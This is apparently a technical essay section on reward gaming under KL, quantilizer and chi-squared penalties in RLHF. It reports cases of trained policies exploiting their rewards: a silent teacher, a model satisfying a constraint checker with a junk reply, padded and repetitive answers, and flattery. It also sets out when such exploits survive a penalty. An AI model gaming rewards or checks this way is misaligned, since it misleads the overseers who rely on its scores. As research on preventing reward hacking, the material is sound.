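With q = 0.1, a harmful answer with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 100,000. But a fault found in 10% of the base answers can appear in every answer without breaking the bound.

Suppose base answers average 200 tokens and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, as in the simple stopping model. The longest 10% of answers then start at 200·ln 10, or about 460 tokens, and average 200 tokens more, so a quantilizer that ranks answers by length averages about 660 tokens. If cost is proportional to length, it rises 3.3-fold, well within the tenfold limit.

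A KL limit is no better at preventing this. The stopping model reaches the same average length as the quantilizer with less KL from the base, 1.1 nats compared with 2.3 (ln 10). A KL limit also protects much less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with a KL of 10 nats has a q of about 1/22,000, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 2.2%. Another policy with the same KL could raise it to about 76%.

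*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing, which chooses at random among the top-scoring options, to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe. But random choice protects only if most of the top-scoring options are good. When the score favors length, the top fraction consists mostly of long answers, so choosing among them at random doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) likewise finds that the strength of such guarantees depends heavily on assumptions, including how common high-reward states are. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that stronger optimization may seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

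Carey's version makes the assumption about the base distribution explicit. It splits true performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit part the designer left out. If the implicit part is never positive and averages at least −k over the human demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. The guarantee is useful only if k is small. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Length bias breaks this condition because the SFT model already pads some of its answers and the reward does not penalize padding.

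The reward can also be too low, for example on a short, correct answer. Such errors weaken the guarantee. If the error is unbounded in both directions, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers scored points indefinitely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed all three rewards. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, but on driving and pinball they did somewhat worse than imitating all the demonstrations. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on hopping, with q = 0.01. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so the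 theory did not predict where the method would work best.

### Heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty makes a flawed reward safe to optimize. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. Whether optimization is safe depends partly on how often the reference policy produces extreme values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

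If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL. The policy in the proof earns more than t with probability c/t, which adds at least about c to the average, and its KL shrinks toward zero as t grows. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Making every reward above 1,000 a million times as likely raises the chance of such a reward from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds about 1.5 to the average and only 0.013 nats of KL. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million also adds about 1.5 to the average, but only 0.00003 nats of KL.

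When the extreme reward values come from error, such a policy is no better than the reference policy despite its high reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A light-tailed reward limits the gain at any given KL. If the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.013 nats allows a gain of at most 0.16. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

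Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time, and otherwise wrote like the reference, would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Its KL would be 13.35 nats, which is a penalty of 0.53 at β = 0.04. For comparison, the longer answers in the WebGPT run added an estimated 6.5 nats while the reward rose by 0.70.

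Length bias fits neither case neatly. It adds a little to the scores of many ordinary answers, so it is not a rare, extreme error. It is also not independent of quality, since longer answers won slightly more often in the WebGPT data. The error and quality therefore tend to rise together at first, but the relationship can reverse among much longer answers, where extra text may add mostly padding or mistakes.

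Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and that obvious weaker assumptions don't guarantee good results. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for answers with quality above 1 or below −1, and has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the answers with errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores never pushes average quality above 1.

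Dependence between error and quality may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under optimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

A light tail also limits length only when the KL is fixed. Fixing β is not enough, because even with exponentially distributed lengths, which are light-tailed, once the reward per token passes a threshold in the stopping model, no finite length is optimal.

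### Behaviors that need only one switch

A policy can easily learn to write longer answers because the reference policy already writes some. But it can also adopt a behavior that the reference almost never shows. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by the language model Mixtral, which was also the reference policy. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

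A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune in this setting because either the policy found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning. The researchers instead built a network whose total KL over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit, and tried limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Both changes added most of their KL at the start and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

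GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. A single older judge is limited evidence of quality, but a teacher that ignores the student is clearly undesirable.

Silence adds little KL because a predictive model adapts to patterns. Suppose the model gives probability w to the hypothesis that the teacher will say nothing from some point in a conversation onward. Each silence makes this hypothesis more credible, so the model must give a run of silences a probability of at least w, however long the run. A policy that always stays silent therefore has a total KL of at most ln(1/w), which is 10 nats if w is 1/22,000.

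Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable pattern and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. After an unprecedented event, a policy can switch to behavior that earns nearly the maximum reward. The KL divergence from the imitator that this switch adds depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, not on how safely the imitated people behaved or how long the policy runs. More training data barely helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

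Mixtral is not such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment supports only part of their argument. Their theory predicts behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that a model can learn a simple behavior in training and keep it up with little further increase in KL divergence.

It also shows a weakness in the choice of reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The policy stayed within 10 nats of a model of human text, but it was probably more than 10 nats from the text people write. In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL, the average KL per token was lower, yet silence was at least as common. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking total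 KL rather than the average per token.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and, with the remaining probability, asks a human for help. If one of those models is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It would also do little about length, because people write long answers and every plausible model of them would assign those answers some probability.

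### When likelihood itself earns a reward

If a policy games its reward by moving away from the reference, rewarding text that is likely under the reference might help. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using prompts that combine a request with a constraint, such as using exactly five numbers. A program checks the constraint but not the quality of the answer. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro met such a constraint by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4" to a request that it could otherwise answer well.

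They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and a weak KL penalty of β = 0.001. One run used only the constraint check as its reward. Another added a bonus of up to 0.1 that rose with the average likelihood the reference policy assigned to the answer's tokens when given the request without the constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers' quality from 1 to 10.

| | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Length in tokens |
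|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| With a limited likelihood bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

With the likelihood bonus, the policy stopped dropping content to satisfy the check and instead wrote long, repetitive answers, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so a typical token went from about 22% to 51% probable.

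Unlike this bonus, a KL penalty measures the sum of log ratios instead of average likelihood, and it also accounts for how varied the policy's answers are. The experiment therefore doesn't show that repetition would survive a strong penalty, only that text can be highly probable under a good model and still be useless.

Yoon and colleagues got better results by limiting the bonus. For each prompt, the reference policy wrote one answer with the constraint and one without. A trained answer earned the bonus only if its likelihood fell between the likelihoods of these two answers, and it earned nothing at all if it was more likely than the unconstrained one. Removing that upper limit lowered quality to 3.51 and lengthened answers to 780 tokens.

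Raising β did not work as well. In the runs with only the constraint check, quality returned to 3.98 at β = 0.05, but constraint satisfaction was just 23.0%. The stronger penalty prevented the gaming because it allowed almost no improvement.

### Does length growth count as reward hacking?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for that proxy then earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic, which normally correlates with short commutes. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps remained stuck.

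By this definition, the growth in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run was not hacking if the simulated annotators were right, since they preferred the longer PPO answers to the SFT answers 58% of the time. It was still *reward gaming* in the sense used here, because the measured reward rose by more than the quality did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gain of 0.70 predicts a win rate of about 67%. A 58% win rate corresponds to a gain of only 0.32, and even that may be too high because the annotators themselves tended to favor length. (This comparison is illustrative, since it treats the average gain as if it applied to every prompt.)

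The two definitions are useful for different purposes. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold identifies when a developer would have done better to keep the reference policy. They deliberately exclude mediocre results that are still better than the reference, and wasteful length often falls in that range. The silent teacher counts as a failure under both definitions, assuming the judge was right.

Their definition leads to a guarantee for a different penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

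χ² = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1.

Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference policy's answers. Let G_proxy and G_true be the policy's improvements over the reference on the two rewards, each measured in standard deviations among those same answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy can't be hacking. In general, the theorem compares policies by all the situations they encounter and the actions they take, which can matter for agents that act over many steps. For single answers, this is the same as comparing the policies' distributions of answers.

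The χ² divergence penalizes improbable text much more heavily than KL does, because it averages the probability ratio itself instead of the ratio's logarithm. If a policy uses a nonsense string in 1% of its answers, and the reference policy gives that string a probability of one in a trillion, this adds about 0.22 nats to KL but about 100 million to χ².

However, it does not prevent answers from growing longer. Suppose the reward measures only length, reference lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 200 tokens, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality. With the penalty strength that the theorem implies, the optimal policy produces no answers shorter than about 70 tokens. Above that cutoff, it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to how far the length exceeds the cutoff. Its answers average about 470 tokens. The bound also guarantees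 that true quality is at least 0.19 standard deviations higher than the reference's. In this example, the penalty allows a large increase in length because longer answers are somewhat better on average.

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation across random seeds, so the evidence that χ² works better for RLHF is weak. The larger reward model may also share the smaller one's bias toward longer responses.

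### When an exploit survives

These cases suggest a criterion for residual exploits, the forms of gaming that persist under a KL penalty. Suppose that a fraction p of the reference policy's answers have some feature, and that the feature raises an answer's reward by g. The optimal policy multiplies the feature's odds by exp(g/β), so the feature appears in half of the answers when

g = β·ln((1 − p)/p).

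| How often the reference shows the feature | Reward advantage needed to reach half of answers, at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.40 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.11 |
| The best sequence from the adversarial search | about 54 |

For a behavior that lasts many tokens, p is the probability of the whole run. If one unlikely switch makes everything after it likely, as with silence, p is not much smaller than the probability of the switch. But in the sequence from the adversarial search, nearly every token is improbable, and the sequence adds about 10 nats per token. One of the silent teachers could use only that much in an entire conversation.

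An exploit should therefore survive if it raises the reward model's score and either the reference policy already produces it often or a single low-KL switch can sustain it. Either condition keeps the added KL low, though a large enough reward can outweigh a high KL.

The reward condition matters even for common behaviors. For example, answers did not grow when Singhal and colleagues trained for harmlessness, where the reward did not favor length. Yoon and colleagues' results with different values of β also fit the criterion, since their policy stopped sacrificing quality once the penalty was strong enough. However, the criterion came from the cases in this section, so their agreement with it is a weak test. Flattery, formatting and gibberish provide a few more cases to test it on.

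Soft optimization should easily let **flattery** through. Models trained on human text often praise and agree with people, and an opening such as "You're right" makes further agreement likely. In LMArena's data, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.58. If a reward model learned that advantage, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 would multiply the odds of a very positive reply by about 1.8 million.

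The direct evidence is more limited. The tone of Llama 4 Maverick and the self-praise in *Writing-Zero*, described earlier, suggest the same thing, but neither case includes measurements of flattery rates before and after training at a known β. Wang and colleagues put sycophancy and inflated politeness in the same class as verbosity and argue that such features are easier to produce than better reasoning, but their classification includes no such measurements.

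**Formatting** meets both conditions for low KL. The reference policy already writes lists, and one bullet point makes the next more likely. The reward for formatting may be small, though. LMSYS estimated coefficients for the effect of lists on human votes. At β = 0.04, a reward with those coefficients would multiply the odds of an answer with one standard deviation more list items by about 16 if the estimate doesn't control for length, and by 2.2 if it does. Formatting should therefore increase, but partly as a by-product of length. A reward model may weigh lists differently from the people who voted.

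**Gibberish** should usually disappear, and the RLHF results of Laidlaw and colleagues are consistent with that. Training without a penalty eventually produces nonsense, whereas their best KL-penalized policies scored above the reference. One exception is the "pls halp" summaries that Stiennon and colleagues saw under a weak penalty. These followed a fixed template, the sort of pattern a language model readily continues once it has started. Heavy-tailed errors would be another, because the reward for an improbable answer could then be large enough to outweigh almost any KL.

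The criterion describes the optimal policy, and training may not reach it. A policy can't learn from an exploit it never samples. This gives some extra protection against rare behaviors but almost none against common ones, such as writing at length. Even the silent strategy was not certain to emerge. Cohen and colleagues trained four teachers with a limit of 10 nats and discarded one because it hadn't learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.
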